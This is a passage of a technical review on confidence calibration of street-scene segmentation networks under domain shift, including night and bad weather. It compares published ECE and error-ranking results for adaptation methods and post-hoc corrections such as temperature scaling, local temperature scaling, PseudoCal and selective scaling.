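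De Jorge and colleagues also tested SegFormer-B0, and their ACDC results start at about 18 per cent. The choice of bins is unlikely to explain the difference, since they found that it hardly mattered. Image size might explain it, because shrinking a dark photograph averages neighbouring pixels and removes some of the camera noise, which could change both accuracy and confidence. The two groups may also have used different trained weights. Running one set of weights at both image sizes would be a simple test of the effect of image size.

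Until someone does that, the evidence only places the calibration error of unadapted networks on ACDC between about 8 and 22 per cent, without class averaging. Even 8 per cent is several times the error de Jorge and colleagues measured on Cityscapes.

Higher accuracy again did not come with better calibration. DDPS-B0 had a higher mIoU than SegFormer-B0 (48.4 against 46.5) but also a higher ECE. Its confidence was also slightly worse at separating wrong pixels from right ones. A randomly chosen wrong pixel had lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one with probability 0.82 for DDPS-B0 and 0.84 for SegFormer-B0.

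### Night on its own

A search of preprints found no ECE for Dark Zurich or for ACDC's night images alone. The pooled ACDC results are weak evidence about calibration at night, because only about a quarter of the images were taken at night. *DTBS* (2024) lists 106 night images among the 406 in the validation set.

A pooled ECE of 20 per cent could mean 20 per cent in every condition. If the network was overconfident throughout, it could equally mean 12 per cent in fog, rain and snow and 44 per cent at night:

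0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 44 = 20

Calibration may well be worse than average at night. Sakaridis and colleagues consider objects harder to recognise at night than in fog, partly because street lamps and headlights illuminate a scene so differently from daylight. Calibration could still degrade less than accuracy if a network became much less confident in the dark.

ACDC has a separate test for uncertainty, and Sakaridis and colleagues report its results for each condition, including night. The test uses a version of UIoU averaged over thresholds, which doesn't measure calibration. The networks were trained on labelled images of the condition they were tested in, so their results are a poor guide to how daytime networks behave.

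The test indicates how much confidence estimates could improve at identifying invalid regions. In one condition, RefineNet scored 60.6 when its highest class probability served as confidence and 67.9 when confidence came from the annotators' invalid marks. Its class predictions were the same in both cases, so the 7.3-point gain comes entirely from the annotators' marks of which regions they could not read.

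Measuring night calibration separately for valid and invalid pixels would be useful, since opposite errors in the two groups could cancel in a single ECE. Dark Zurich already has the labels for this.

### Foundation models in bad weather

The BRAVO challenge tested more recent networks, including some built on vision foundation models. One part of the test measured accuracy and calibration on altered or difficult images, and the other measured whether a network could detect objects of unknown classes (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024, *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*). The challenge received nearly 100 submissions, and its organisers stress the value of large-scale pretraining and simple network designs.

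*First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (2024) describes a network that combines DINOv2 with a linear decoder, which turns features into labels in one simple step. The paper reports an overall score of 77.9, 10.1 points above the best entry from another team. ACDC is one of six image sets in the challenge, but the score for each set combines calibration with accuracy and the detection of unknown objects. A high score on ACDC therefore doesn't establish that a network's confidence matched its accuracy there.

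The team's most accurate network, a larger DINOv2 model with a Mask2Former decoder, did relatively poorly on the other measures. Another of its networks, based on DeiT-III, had a low overall score but an ECE of only 1.7 per cent. BRAVO covers several kinds of image, so that figure is not specific to night images.

The decoder may matter as much as the foundation model. In tests on ACDC by de Jorge and colleagues, Mask2Former with an ordinary Transformer encoder also had the highest mIoU but weak error ranking. Testing DINOv2 with both decoders on the same night images and reporting ECE and PRR for each would show whether the weakness comes from the decoder.

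## Before-and-after comparisons of domain adaptation

Adaptation usually improves a segmentation network's calibration, but the network is still clearly worse calibrated than one trained on target labels. Li and colleagues compared unadapted and adapted networks on three shifts and found lower ECE after adaptation on all three. However, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that the more accurate adapted networks were also more confident about the pixels they still got wrong.

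### Calibration error before and after

Li and colleagues tested DACS, DAFormer, MIC and DiDA, a newer method from the same group that uses degraded images to bridge the two domains. For comparison, they trained some networks on source data only and others on target labels. The table gives ECE in per cent, averaged over classes and computed from uncorrected confidence.

| Shift | Method | Unadapted | Adapted | Target-trained | Share of gap closed |
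|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 to Cityscapes | DACS | 29.4 | 22.9 | 9.3 | 32% |
| | DAFormer | 21.0 | 12.6 | 6.3 | 58% |
| | MIC | 18.1 | 10.4 | 5.9 | 63% |
| | DiDA | 18.1 | 9.1 | 5.9 | 74% |
| SYNTHIA to Cityscapes | DACS | 36.4 | 27.3 | 9.3 | 34% |
| | DAFormer | 27.1 | 18.7 | 6.3 | 40% |
| | MIC | 23.6 | 16.7 | 5.9 | 39% |
| | DiDA | 23.6 | 15.5 | 5.9 | 46% |
| Cityscapes to ACDC | DACS | 44.3 | 32.5 | 18.4 | 46% |
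| | DAFormer | 32.7 | 22.8 | 12.6 | 49% |
| | MIC | 25.8 | 18.9 | 8.8 | 41% |
| | DiDA | 25.8 | 17.6 | 8.8 | 48% |

The last column is calculated from the other three:

share closed = (unadapted − adapted) / (unadapted − target-trained)

For DAFormer on GTA5 to Cityscapes, this is (20.98 − 12.55) / (20.98 − 6.32) = 0.575, or 58 per cent.

Adaptation lowered ECE by 22 to 50 per cent. The adapted networks still had 1.5 to 3 times the ECE of the target-trained ones. MIC and DiDA have the same unadapted figures, so the twelve comparisons use only nine unadapted results.

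The share of the ECE gap between the unadapted and target-trained networks that adaptation closes depends heavily on the unadapted network's ECE. DAFormer lowered ECE by 8.4 points from either synthetic dataset, which closed 58 per cent of the gap from GTA5 but only 40 per cent from SYNTHIA, where the gap was larger. The SYNTHIA shares are also approximate, because the target-trained figures probably cover 19 classes and the others 16.

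Calibration seems to improve less than accuracy. MIC closed 63 per cent of the ECE gap from GTA5, compared with about four-fifths of the mIoU gap in the figures from Chattopadhyay and colleagues. In all twelve comparisons, adaptation also closed more of the gap in NLL, which rewards accuracy as well as calibration, than in ECE. For MIC from GTA5, it closed 77 per cent of the NLL gap. Shares of gaps in different measures aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern fits Li and colleagues' complaint that calibration has not kept pace with accuracy.

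A large improvement can still leave a network with poor probabilities. On ACDC, DACS lowered NLL from 4.70 to 2.93, barely below the 2.94 that a network would get by assigning every class equal probability.

The choice of network can affect calibration as much as adaptation does. Without adaptation, the Transformer that MIC uses had a lower ECE on all three shifts than DeepLabV2 adapted with DACS. On the shift from GTA5, for example, its ECE was 18.1 per cent, compared with 22.9 per cent for the adapted DeepLabV2. Someone with an old convolutional network might therefore improve calibration more by replacing it than by adapting it.

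The paper's table on ways of mixing images almost certainly contains a copying error. It lists the ECE of DAFormer adapted from GTA5 as 22.89 per cent, which is higher than the unadapted network's 20.98 per cent and would contradict the paper's main result. But 22.89 is the figure for DACS, and three other tables give 12.55 per cent for DAFormer.

The ACDC results don't show whether adaptation improves calibration at night, because Li and colleagues pool night images with fog, rain and snow. DAFormer's 9.8-point fall could come entirely from the other three conditions.

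### More accurate networks with more confident errors

Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared entropy minimisation with HRDA, which uses self-training, for adapting a network from GTA5 to Cityscapes. They added MIC to both methods and tried each on two networks, DeepLabv2 and DAFormer. Each training run lasted 40,000 steps, and they evaluated the last checkpoint because choosing the best one would have required target labels.

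The table gives their results without any correction. ECE is in per cent and averaged over images, so it isn't comparable with the figures from Li and colleagues.

| Network | Adaptation, with MIC | mIoU | ECE | ECE on wrong pixels | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv2 | Entropy minimisation | 47.8 | 4.93 | 70.1 | 48.9 |
| DeepLabv2 | HRDA | 64.1 | 3.52 | 78.9 | 63.2 |
| DAFormer | Entropy minimisation | 65.7 | 5.34 | 77.7 | 45.9 |
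| DAFormer | HRDA | 75.6 | 2.86 | 81.9 | 68.9 |

With both networks, HRDA gave higher accuracy, lower overall ECE and better ranking of errors, but a higher ECE on wrong pixels. On DeepLabv2, the mean confidence on errors was 75.8 per cent with entropy minimisation and 86.5 per cent with HRDA.

The table compares adapted networks with each other, so it isn't a before-and-after test. Chattopadhyay and colleagues make that comparison by plotting confidence on errors for three DAFormer networks: one unadapted, one adapted by entropy minimisation and one adapted by HRDA. Confidence on errors and mIoU both rise at each step. This is the direct evidence that adaptation raises confidence on errors, but it covers only one network design on one shift. They don't report the unadapted network's overall ECE, so their experiments can't confirm or refute the falls in ECE that Li and colleagues measured.

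HRDA also differs from entropy minimisation in using high-resolution crops, a different optimiser and a loss that keeps the network's features close to those it learned from ImageNet. Any of these could have affected confidence, so the results don't isolate the effect of self-training.

Entropy minimisation produced the less confident errors, which is a little surprising because its loss directly rewards confidence. The loss weights may explain this. Chattopadhyay and colleagues gave the entropy loss a weight of 0.001 and HRDA's pseudo-label loss a weight of 1. Both networks also trained on MIC's pseudo-labels, again with a weight of 1. Hard pseudo-labels may therefore have raised confidence more than the entropy loss did in either network, although nobody has tested this separately.

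Errors can also become more confident when only the network changes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used the same adaptation method with different networks on VisDA, an object-recognition task with synthetic training images and real test images. Replacing a convolutional network with a Transformer raised accuracy from 81.0 to 92.5 per cent and lowered ECE from 14.3 to 7.7 per cent, but mean confidence on errors rose from 82.8 to 89.1 per cent. More accurate networks may therefore make more confident errors in general, whether or not the extra accuracy comes from adaptation.

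However, more accurate networks don't always have lower ECE. With entropy minimisation, DAFormer scored 18 mIoU points higher than DeepLabv2, but its ECE was slightly higher and its PRR slightly lower.

### Why the two findings are compatible

The two papers don't contradict each other, because Li and colleagues did not measure confidence on errors. If the number of errors drops enough, overall ECE can fall even while the remaining errors become more confident, as in the earlier invented example.

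The DeepLabv2 results give an idea of how many fewer are enough. Errors contribute their share of the pixels, multiplied by their mean confidence, to the gap between confidence and accuracy. If mean confidence on errors rises from 75.8 to 86.5 per cent, this contribution stays the same when the share of wrong pixels falls to

75.8 / 86.5 = 0.88

of its earlier value. A 12 per cent reduction in errors is therefore enough to offset the rise. Chattopadhyay and colleagues don't report the share of wrong pixels, but mIoU rose by 16 points, so the reduction was probably much larger.

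If correctly classified pixels also become more confident, they offset less of the overconfidence on misclassified ones, so the reduction needed to lower the overall gap is somewhat larger than 12 per cent.

This rise in confidence on correct pixels can also explain why HRDA ranked errors better. Suppose half of a network's correct pixels have a confidence of 0.70, the other half have 0.99, and all its errors have 0.76. The errors are in the middle of the confidence ranking, so PRR is 0. If adaptation raises the 0.70 pixels to 0.90 and the errors to 0.86, the errors have higher confidence than before but now rank below every correct pixel, so PRR is 100.

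Li and colleagues also report a result outside driving that probably shows both effects in the same network. They adapted a network that finds mitochondria in microscope images of rat tissue to work on images of human tissue. With one adaptation method, ECE on the mitochondria fell from 20.7 to 19.8 per cent and the Brier score from 0.62 to 0.41, but NLL rose from 0.83 to 1.60. Very confident errors raise NLL much more than the Brier score, so adaptation most likely removed many errors but left some where the network assigned the correct class a probability close to zero.

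NLL fell in all twelve driving comparisons. If some errors became more confident there too, the gain in accuracy outweighed them.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe better adaptation methods as more prone to overconfident errors. Their figures support this only in the sense that mean confidence on errors rose. The share of all pixels that were both wrong and highly confident could still have fallen, and the mean may have risen mainly because adaptation corrected low-confidence errors. Neither paper compares confidence on the pixels that both networks got wrong, which would help test this explanation.

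### Which measure suits which use

For a car that withholds every label below a fixed confidence, what matters is how many wrong pixels lie above the cut-off. Mean confidence on errors sets a minimum for this. If the mean is m and the cut-off is t, the share of errors at or above the cut-off is at least

(m − t) / (1 − t)

because no confidence can exceed 1 and every error below the cut-off has a confidence below t. With a cut-off of 0.80, at least 32 per cent of the errors made by DeepLabv2 with HRDA would go unflagged. With entropy minimisation, mean confidence on errors is below the cut-off, so the formula gives no minimum.

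HRDA could still leave fewer unflagged errors in total, because it makes fewer errors. Neither group reports the figure that would be most useful for this car, the share of all pixels that are wrong and have confidence above the cut-off.

A cut-off chosen before adaptation may also stop working afterwards. In the ranking example, a cut-off of 0.80 would catch every error before adaptation, but also withhold half the correct labels. After adaptation it would catch none of the errors, even though PRR has risen to 100. A cut-off of 0.88 would catch them all, but finding that number normally requires labelled target images.

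If the car instead withholds a fixed share of its predicted labels, such as the least confident 10 per cent, only the ranking of predictions by confidence matters. PRR is then the better measure, and HRDA does clearly better on it than entropy minimisation. Finding the least confident 10 per cent doesn't require ground-truth labels from the target domain, but measuring how many errors remain in the other 90 per cent does.

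Merging predictions from two sensors depends on their actual confidence values. Overall ECE is relevant, but merging changes a label only where the sensors disagree, and there at least one of them is wrong. For example, a camera network might label a patch of sidewalk as road while a second sensor labels it correctly with a confidence of 0.80. If the more confident label wins, the merged label is correct when the camera's confidence is 0.76 and wrong when it is 0.86. A network with a lower ECE could therefore do more harm where the sensors disagree if its errors were more confident.

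A planner that used the probabilities directly, for example by slowing down when the chance of a pedestrian ahead exceeded some limit, would need good calibration for the person class in particular. The class-averaged ECE from Li and colleagues comes closer to measuring this than a per-image ECE, but it still combines 19 classes and uses only the highest probability at each pixel. A pixel with probabilities of 0.65 for road and 0.30 for person would not count as a person prediction.

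The important measure for selecting pseudo-labels is the share of labels above the confidence threshold that are correct in each class. Overall ECE can be low even if most of the accepted bicycle labels are wrong.

### Cases where adaptation may have raised calibration error

The clearest reported rise in expected calibration error (ECE) comes from image classification. *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* covers twelve shifts in Office-Home, a collection of object images in different styles. Accuracy and ECE were both higher with MDD, the newest adaptation method in the comparison, than with the unadapted ResNet-50.

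The methods date from 2020 or earlier, and unadapted segmentation networks may simply have had more accuracy to gain on the street-scene shifts.

A possible before-and-after comparison in street scenes comes from source-free adaptation, where the network adapts to target images without access to the labelled source images. In *Cal-SFDA*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) trained DeepLabV2 on SYNTHIA with an added loss for calibration error, then adapted it to Cityscapes without the source images. The table shows results for this network through adaptation.

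| Network | mIoU, 16 classes | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted, with the calibration loss | 37.2 | 18.7 |
| Partly built versions of the adaptation method | 40.0 to 40.7 | 16.1 to 17.8 |
| Full adaptation method | 43.0 | 22.3 |

The partial versions improved both accuracy and calibration, but the full method had a higher ECE than the unadapted network. The last component was a symmetric cross-entropy loss, which adds a second term with the prediction and the pseudo-label swapped. Adding it raised mIoU from 40.5 to 43.0 and ECE from 16.6 to 22.3 per cent. The extra term also rewards agreement with the pseudo-label, so it may have further raised confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between accuracy and calibration.

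But adaptation may not have raised ECE at all. Another table in the paper gives an ECE of 23.0 per cent for what appears to be the same unadapted network, with identical mIoU. Against that baseline, the full method lowered ECE slightly. The paper does not explain why the two baseline figures differ.

Whichever value is right, the choice of checkpoint had a large effect on ECE. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a checkpoint from the source training, and ECE on Cityscapes ranged from 20.2 to 27.1 per cent. This 6.9-point range is almost twice the possible rise from adaptation. It is also slightly larger than the 6.5-point improvement that Li and colleagues report for DACS from GTA5, although the two groups may have calculated ECE differently.

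Source-free adaptation can fail outright. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, entropy minimisation alone reached 26.0 mIoU from GTA5, against 37.4 for their own unadapted network, and IoU on sidewalk fell to zero. The paper doesn't report ECE for this baseline, but it probably rose, because entropy minimisation raises confidence even when accuracy falls. The methods that Li and colleagues tested kept training on correct source labels, which may be one reason they avoided this failure.

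### How much could be chance or accuracy alone

The fall in ECE between the two DeepLabv2 networks is small enough that chance could explain part of it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report standard errors for their segmentation results, but these measure variation between images, not between training runs. They repeated their main object-recognition experiments with three random seeds. For the Transformer adapted without correction, the standard errors were 0.49 points for ECE, 1.29 for confidence on errors and 2.12 for PRR.

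If segmentation results varied this much between runs, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of roughly 1.2 points for ECE, 3.2 for confidence on errors and 5.2 for PRR. On DeepLabv2, HRDA lowered ECE by 1.4 points, barely more than one standard deviation. It raised confidence on errors by 10.7 points and PRR by 14.3, each about three standard deviations. At least on this network, the changes in those two measures are therefore less likely than the change in overall ECE to be due to variation between runs.

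Li and colleagues trained each model three times for a separate test of ensembles, so they could have reported how much the results varied, but they did not. Their overall finding is unlikely to be due to chance because the direction is consistent across three shifts, but differences of a point or two between methods may not mean much. All the adapted results in their table come from one research group, and two of the four methods share their reference networks.

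Both groups proposed methods for improving calibration, so they had a reason to show that ordinary adapted networks were badly calibrated. Li and colleagues' finding of improvement from adaptation alone is more convincing because it went against that incentive. But researchers have spent years refining adaptation methods on the same 500 Cityscapes validation images, so adapted networks may look somewhat better there than on new streets.

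None of these studies was designed to compare networks at equal accuracy, but two of the networks tested by Chattopadhyay and colleagues had similar accuracy. DeepLabv2 with HRDA reached 64.1 mIoU, and DAFormer with entropy minimisation reached 65.7.

| | DeepLabv2 with HRDA | DAFormer with entropy minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| mIoU | 64.1 | 65.7 |
| ECE | 3.52 | 5.34 |
| Mean confidence on errors | 86.5 | 82.8 |
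| PRR | 63.2 | 45.9 |

The network adapted with HRDA had the lower ECE and much better ranking, but more confident errors. Its DeepLabV2 design probably doesn't explain the lower ECE, since that design was the worst calibrated in every comparison by Li and colleagues. The adaptation method therefore seems to affect confidence in ways that mIoU doesn't capture. But networks with similar mIoU can have different shares of wrong pixels, which would directly affect ECE.

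A second pair of networks with similar accuracy suggests the opposite. Li and colleagues adapted DeepLabV2 from GTA5 with DACS and reported 51.9 mIoU and an ECE of 22.9 per cent. Chattopadhyay and colleagues reported 53.0 mIoU for an unadapted HRDA network. If Li and colleagues used the same design with MIC, its ECE without adaptation was only 18.1 per cent. Adaptation may have made DeepLabV2 more overconfident than an equally accurate unadapted network would be, but the difference in network design could explain the gap equally well.

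Saving checkpoints throughout adaptation would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could match an early checkpoint of a strong adapted network with an unadapted network of the same design and pixel accuracy, then compare the two networks' mean confidence separately for correctly and incorrectly classified pixels.

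## Experiments that correct confidence after training

Rescaling a trained network's raw scores can correct its confidence without retraining. On street scenes this usually lowers expected calibration error (ECE), but the benefit depends on the images used to fit the correction. Li and colleagues tested twelve combinations of adaptation method and shift. A correction fitted on labelled source images lowered ECE by 11 to 25 per cent. PseudoCal, which uses unlabelled target images, lowered it by 21 to 43 per cent. On ACDC, which covers night and bad weather, ECE stayed at about 14 per cent or higher with either correction.

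### One temperature for every pixel

Temperature scaling, the simplest correction, divides every raw score by the same positive number, the temperature T, before the softmax. For example, a pixel with scores of 4 for road, 1 for sidewalk and 0 for terrain has a confidence of 0.94 without scaling. With T = 2, the scores become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops to 0.74. A temperature above 1 lowers every confidence, and one below 1 raises it.

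Temperature scaling divides each pixel's class scores by a positive number, which doesn't change which score is highest, so the predicted labels and mIoU stay the same. This makes the results easier to interpret than comparisons before and after adaptation. When temperature scaling lowered the NLL of DAFormer, adapted from GTA5, from 0.91 to 0.80, the whole improvement came from changes in confidence.

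Temperature scaling can change the ranking of pixels by confidence, but only because the pixels have different numbers of strong rival classes. A pixel with scores of 6, 5 and 0 has a confidence of 0.73, and one with scores of 2, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.79. At T = 2, these confidences drop to 0.60 and 0.58, which reverses their order. The order could not change if there were only two classes.

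A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence of both correct and incorrect labels. If a car withholds labels with confidence below 0.80, scaling a pixel's confidence from 0.94 to 0.74 makes the car withhold that pixel's label, even if the label is right. Raising the cut-off would have nearly the same effect. Temperature scaling is more useful when the confidence value itself matters, such as when a car merges predictions from two sensors.

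### Why a source temperature is usually too low

Researchers normally choose T by minimising NLL on labelled images held out from training. In domain adaptation, only the source images have labels, and the network makes fewer errors on them than on target images.

Suppose every pixel has scores of 4, 1 and 0, and the network is right on 90 per cent of source pixels but only 70 per cent of target pixels. A temperature of about 1.2 matches confidence to accuracy on the source, but the target needs about 2.2. Using the source temperature on the target lowers confidence from 0.94 to 0.90, which reduces overconfidence only from 0.24 to 0.20.

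Li and colleagues found that the best temperatures for GTA5 and Cityscapes differed notably. Such a difference can greatly affect calibration. In Penso and Goldberger's image classification results, given earlier, a temperature fitted on source labels left several times the calibration error of one fitted on target labels.

Temperature scaling also applies the same temperature to every pixel. NLL averages over pixels, so the classes that cover the most area, such as road, building and sky, largely determine that temperature, even if riders and traffic signs need a higher one. Calibration can also vary with position. On the general dataset ADE20K, Wang and colleagues found that networks were worse calibrated along object boundaries than inside objects.

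Local temperature scaling (LTS) trains a small extra network to predict a separate temperature for each pixel from the image and the raw scores. All of a pixel's scores are still divided by the same temperature, so its label doesn't change. But two pixels with identical scores can get different confidences, so LTS could improve the ranking of errors in a way that a single temperature can't.

### Corrections compared on adapted networks

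The table shows the ECE, in per cent and averaged over classes, that Li and colleagues measured for DAFormer after adaptation. The last row is for a network trained on target labels, without correction.

| Correction | GTA5 to Cityscapes | SYNTHIA to Cityscapes | Cityscapes to ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 18.7 | 22.8 |
| One source temperature | 10.3 | 16.6 | 20.2 |
| Source temperatures per pixel | 9.6 | 15.9 | 19.3 |
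| Ensemble of three networks | 9.1 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| PseudoCal | 8.2 | 14.5 | 17.6 |
| PseudoCal with temperatures per pixel | 7.6 | 13.9 | 16.8 |
| Target-trained network | 6.3 | 6.3 | 12.6 |

The source temperature removed 2.3 points of error on the shift from GTA5 and 2.7 on ACDC. The reductions were similar, but there was far more error to remove in bad weather. PseudoCal closed 70 per cent of the gap to the target-trained network on the shift from GTA5 and about half of it on ACDC.

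Some corrected networks were about as well calibrated as the target-trained one. For MIC adapted from GTA5, PseudoCal lowered ECE from 10.4 to 6.0 per cent, or to 5.6 per cent with per-pixel temperatures. The target-trained network had an ECE of 5.9 per cent, but it was not corrected, so this figure is a reference point rather than the best achievable. On ACDC, the same two corrections left MIC at 14.6 and 14.0 per cent, well above the target-trained network's 8.8.

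Li and colleagues also built an ensemble by training each network three times with different random seeds and averaging the raw scores, which can change labels as well as confidence. For DAFormer, the ensemble had a slightly higher ECE than PseudoCal on all three shifts but a lower Brier score, which suggests that it was more accurate. The ensemble requires three training runs, and the car has to run three networks. MC dropout, here with five runs of one network, lowered ECE from 12.6 to 10.4 per cent on the shift from GTA5. A source temperature lowered it by about as much and takes almost no computation to apply.

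Li and colleagues compared these corrections with their own method, DA-Cal, which learns temperatures during adaptation. They had little reason to tune the corrections carefully, so the table may understate how well they can work.

### Stand-ins for target labels

PseudoCal, from 2024, makes a test set from unlabelled target images using mixup, which blends two images into one, for instance 65 per cent of one street and 35 per cent of another. The network's predictions on the unblended images serve as labels. Blended images are harder to classify, so some of the network's predictions on them disagree with these labels, and the method fits a temperature to those simulated errors. PseudoCal was designed for whole images, and Li and colleagues applied it pixel by pixel.

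The network may not make as many errors on the blended images as it makes on the target. If it consistently labels a sidewalk as road, it may do so before and after blending, and PseudoCal would count the prediction as correct. The same could happen if the network is confidently wrong about large areas of night sky. This might be why PseudoCal left so much error on ACDC, but nobody has tested it.

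Penso and Goldberger use a more direct method, estimating the network's accuracy on the target without target labels and fitting the temperature so that confidence matches the estimate. In the example above, a correct estimate of 70 per cent would give the right temperature of 2.2. An estimate of 80 per cent would give about 1.65 and leave the network overconfident by 0.10, because any error in the estimate becomes an equal error in confidence.

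Their experiments covered only image classification. For street scenes, an estimate of overall accuracy would mostly reflect road, building and sky, so it could be accurate even if confidence on pedestrians was wrong. Afrin and Shihab's proof also applies here, so no method that uses only source labels and unlabelled target images can guarantee calibration on the target.

Another option is to fit temperatures on generated images of night and other missing conditions, as Loiseau and colleagues (2023) did. This avoids relying on daytime images alone, but how well the temperatures work on real nights is limited by how closely the network's errors on generated nights match its errors on real ones.

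### When source scaling makes calibration worse

A temperature fitted on source data can be worse than no correction. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested this on the VisDA object-recognition task, using 80 per cent of its synthetic images for training and the other 20 per cent to fit the temperature. The table shows the effect on a network they had trained with AUGCAL. All values except PRR are in per cent.

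| | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| ECE | 7.2 | 8.0 |
| Mean confidence on errors | 87.6 | 92.8 |
| PRR | 66.5 | 66.1 |

Mean confidence on the wrong labels rose after scaling. Since scaling can't change which labels are wrong, the temperature must have been below 1. The network must therefore have looked underconfident on the held-out synthetic images, and the correction made it more confident everywhere, including on real photographs, where it was already too confident.

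This can happen when a network is almost always right on source images but only moderately confident. If the network in the earlier example were right on 99 per cent of source pixels, its source confidence of 0.94 would be too low, and the best source temperature would be about 0.63. Applying that temperature to the target would widen the gap from 0.24 to 0.29. The held-out VisDA images come from the same synthetic collection as the training images, so very high accuracy on them is plausible.

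Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute the failure to fitting the temperature on synthetic rather than real images. Fitting it on synthetic images altered with PASTA gave almost the same result, with an ECE of 8.0 per cent. They report that scaling also made an ordinary adapted network worse, whichever set of images they used to fit the temperature.

The street-scene networks tested by Li and colleagues probably avoided this because they were still overconfident on the held-out source images. Networks trained on game frames may not be overconfident on held-out frames from the same game. The standard network in Cygert and colleagues' study had an ECE of only 0.16 per cent on GTA5, so a temperature fitted there would have been close to 1 and would barely have reduced the network's 23 per cent ECE on Cityscapes.

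### Daytime corrections in India and in bad weather

De Jorge and colleagues also tried to correct the confidence of their Cityscapes networks. They fitted the corrections on some of the Cityscapes validation cities and tested them on the remaining cities and on IDD and ACDC. Unlike the other groups, they were not promoting a method of their own.

A single temperature fitted on Cityscapes improved calibration overall, most of all for SegFormer networks, which had the highest ECE on Cityscapes and IDD before scaling. But the relative gains on IDD and ACDC were marginal, and ECE remained much higher there than on Cityscapes. Newer designs were not clearly better calibrated than ResNet networks, with or without scaling.

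They then sorted the calibration images into 16 clusters according to the network's internal features and fitted a temperature to each cluster. A new image gets the temperature of the nearest cluster. With clusters from Cityscapes only, this method helped little on IDD and ACDC. They also randomly changed the colour, brightness and contrast of some calibration images to make the clusters more varied, but this did not reliably help either.

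The likely reason is that daytime Cityscapes images contain no cluster resembling a street at night, so a night image gets the temperature of the nearest daytime cluster. When de Jorge and colleagues included labelled images from all three datasets, night images fell into clusters with other night images. ECE improved significantly, and in most cases came close to the ECE from fitting on the test dataset alone. Clustering can therefore let one network work under several known conditions, but it requires labelled examples of each.

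LTS, fitted only on Cityscapes, was clearly the best of the three corrections on other datasets, especially ACDC. For some networks it even beat a single temperature fitted on labelled ACDC images, so per-pixel temperatures can remove error that remains even with the best single temperature for bad weather.

Surprisingly, a correction learned from daytime images transfers to fog and darkness. To investigate this, de Jorge and colleagues gave the small network either only the image or only the raw scores. On ACDC, the image-only version worked better, though results varied between designs. Daytime photographs also contain shadows and blurred, distant objects, so the small network may have learned to raise the temperature on such patches, which are common at night. This explanation is a guess, and de Jorge and colleagues didn't separate night images from fog, rain and snow.

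A single temperature worked better than LTS on Cityscapes itself. Adding labelled images from IDD and ACDC to the data used to fit LTS improved its results on those datasets but worsened them on Cityscapes, possibly because images with large calibration errors dominated the training.

### Whether corrections help find errors

De Jorge and colleagues found that LTS sharply improved the ranking of errors (PRR) on ACDC. They saw no significant change in PRR with LTS on the other datasets, or with single or clustered temperatures on any dataset.

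These results roughly match what the arithmetic of each method implies. A single temperature rarely changes how pixels rank by confidence, as the small change in PRR on VisDA shows. Clustered temperatures change the ranking of pixels from different images but hardly change it within one image. Only LTS can lower the confidence of one doubtful patch without affecting the rest of the image.

Clustering barely improved ECE on ACDC, but it gave unfamiliar images higher temperatures than Cityscapes images, which made them easier to recognise from their low average confidence. A car could use this drop in confidence to detect that it had left familiar conditions, even though its confidence in individual labels would still be miscalibrated.

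### Softening only the suspected errors

Selective scaling, proposed by Wang and colleagues, aims to lower confidence only where the predicted label is wrong. A small classifier uses each pixel's class probabilities to predict whether its label is right. The method divides the scores of pixels flagged as wrong by a high temperature. For overconfident networks, the other pixels keep their original scores.

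Suppose 100 pixels all have a confidence of 0.94 and 30 of them are wrong. The classifier flags 20 of the wrong pixels and 10 of the right ones. (In practice, it could do this only if the pixels' probabilities differed.) A temperature of 4 lowers the flagged pixels' confidence to 0.54. ECE drops from 0.24 to 0.12, and two-thirds of the errors now have lower confidence than most correct labels.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on five networks without adaptation. They trained the networks on SYNTHIA or on the real driving images of BDD, and tested them on Cityscapes. The table gives the average ECE over the five networks, in per cent. Wang and colleagues calculated ECE for each image, so these figures aren't comparable with those of Li and colleagues.

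| Correction | SYNTHIA to Cityscapes | BDD to Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 7.7 |
| One source temperature | 26.7 | 7.4 |
| Source temperatures per pixel (LTS) | 29.2 | 7.7 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 28.2 | 7.5 |
| High temperature above an entropy threshold | 23.8 | 6.7 |
| Selective scaling | 22.0 | 6.0 |

Selective scaling had the lowest ECE for every network on both shifts. But on SYNTHIA, a simple entropy threshold adapted from an earlier method, Meta-Cal, achieved about 70 per cent of selective scaling's improvement. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from softening uncertain pixels more than confident ones, with a smaller gain from the trained classifier.

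An average of 22 per cent is still very poor. These networks scored only 30 to 35 mIoU on Cityscapes after training on SYNTHIA. The classifier learns to recognise errors from source images, and its only input is the class probabilities, so it may miss errors that occur only in photographs, particularly very confident ones. Wang and colleagues confirmed that ECE falls as the classifier finds more of the errors. They didn't report PRR, so it is unclear whether the ranking improved as it does in the example.

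The ensemble barely changed ECE in the tests by Wang and colleagues, whereas averaging networks clearly lowered it in the tests by Li and colleagues and by Cygert and colleagues. Wang and colleagues used smaller networks in the ensemble so that it would be no more accurate than the single network. Some of the benefit in the other studies therefore probably came from higher accuracy.

### Three different results for temperatures per pixel

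De Jorge and colleagues found that LTS was the best correction on ACDC. Li and colleagues found it slightly better than a single source temperature in all nine comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.5 points. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, however, four of the five networks trained on SYNTHIA were worse calibrated with LTS than with no correction.

The shift alone can't explain the difference, because LTS also raised ECE for all five networks that Wang and colleagues trained and tested on BDD. They fitted the corrections on only 50 BDD images. A single temperature needs few images, but LTS trains a network to predict one for every pixel, and Wang and colleagues note that this takes more data. Too few calibration images may therefore be the main reason LTS raised ECE on BDD.

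The kind of source image could also matter. De Jorge and colleagues fitted LTS on real photographs, where dark or blurred patches look somewhat like those in bad weather. LTS fitted on game frames may not learn the same link between appearance and error. Li and colleagues got small gains with game frames, but their networks had already adapted to Cityscapes.

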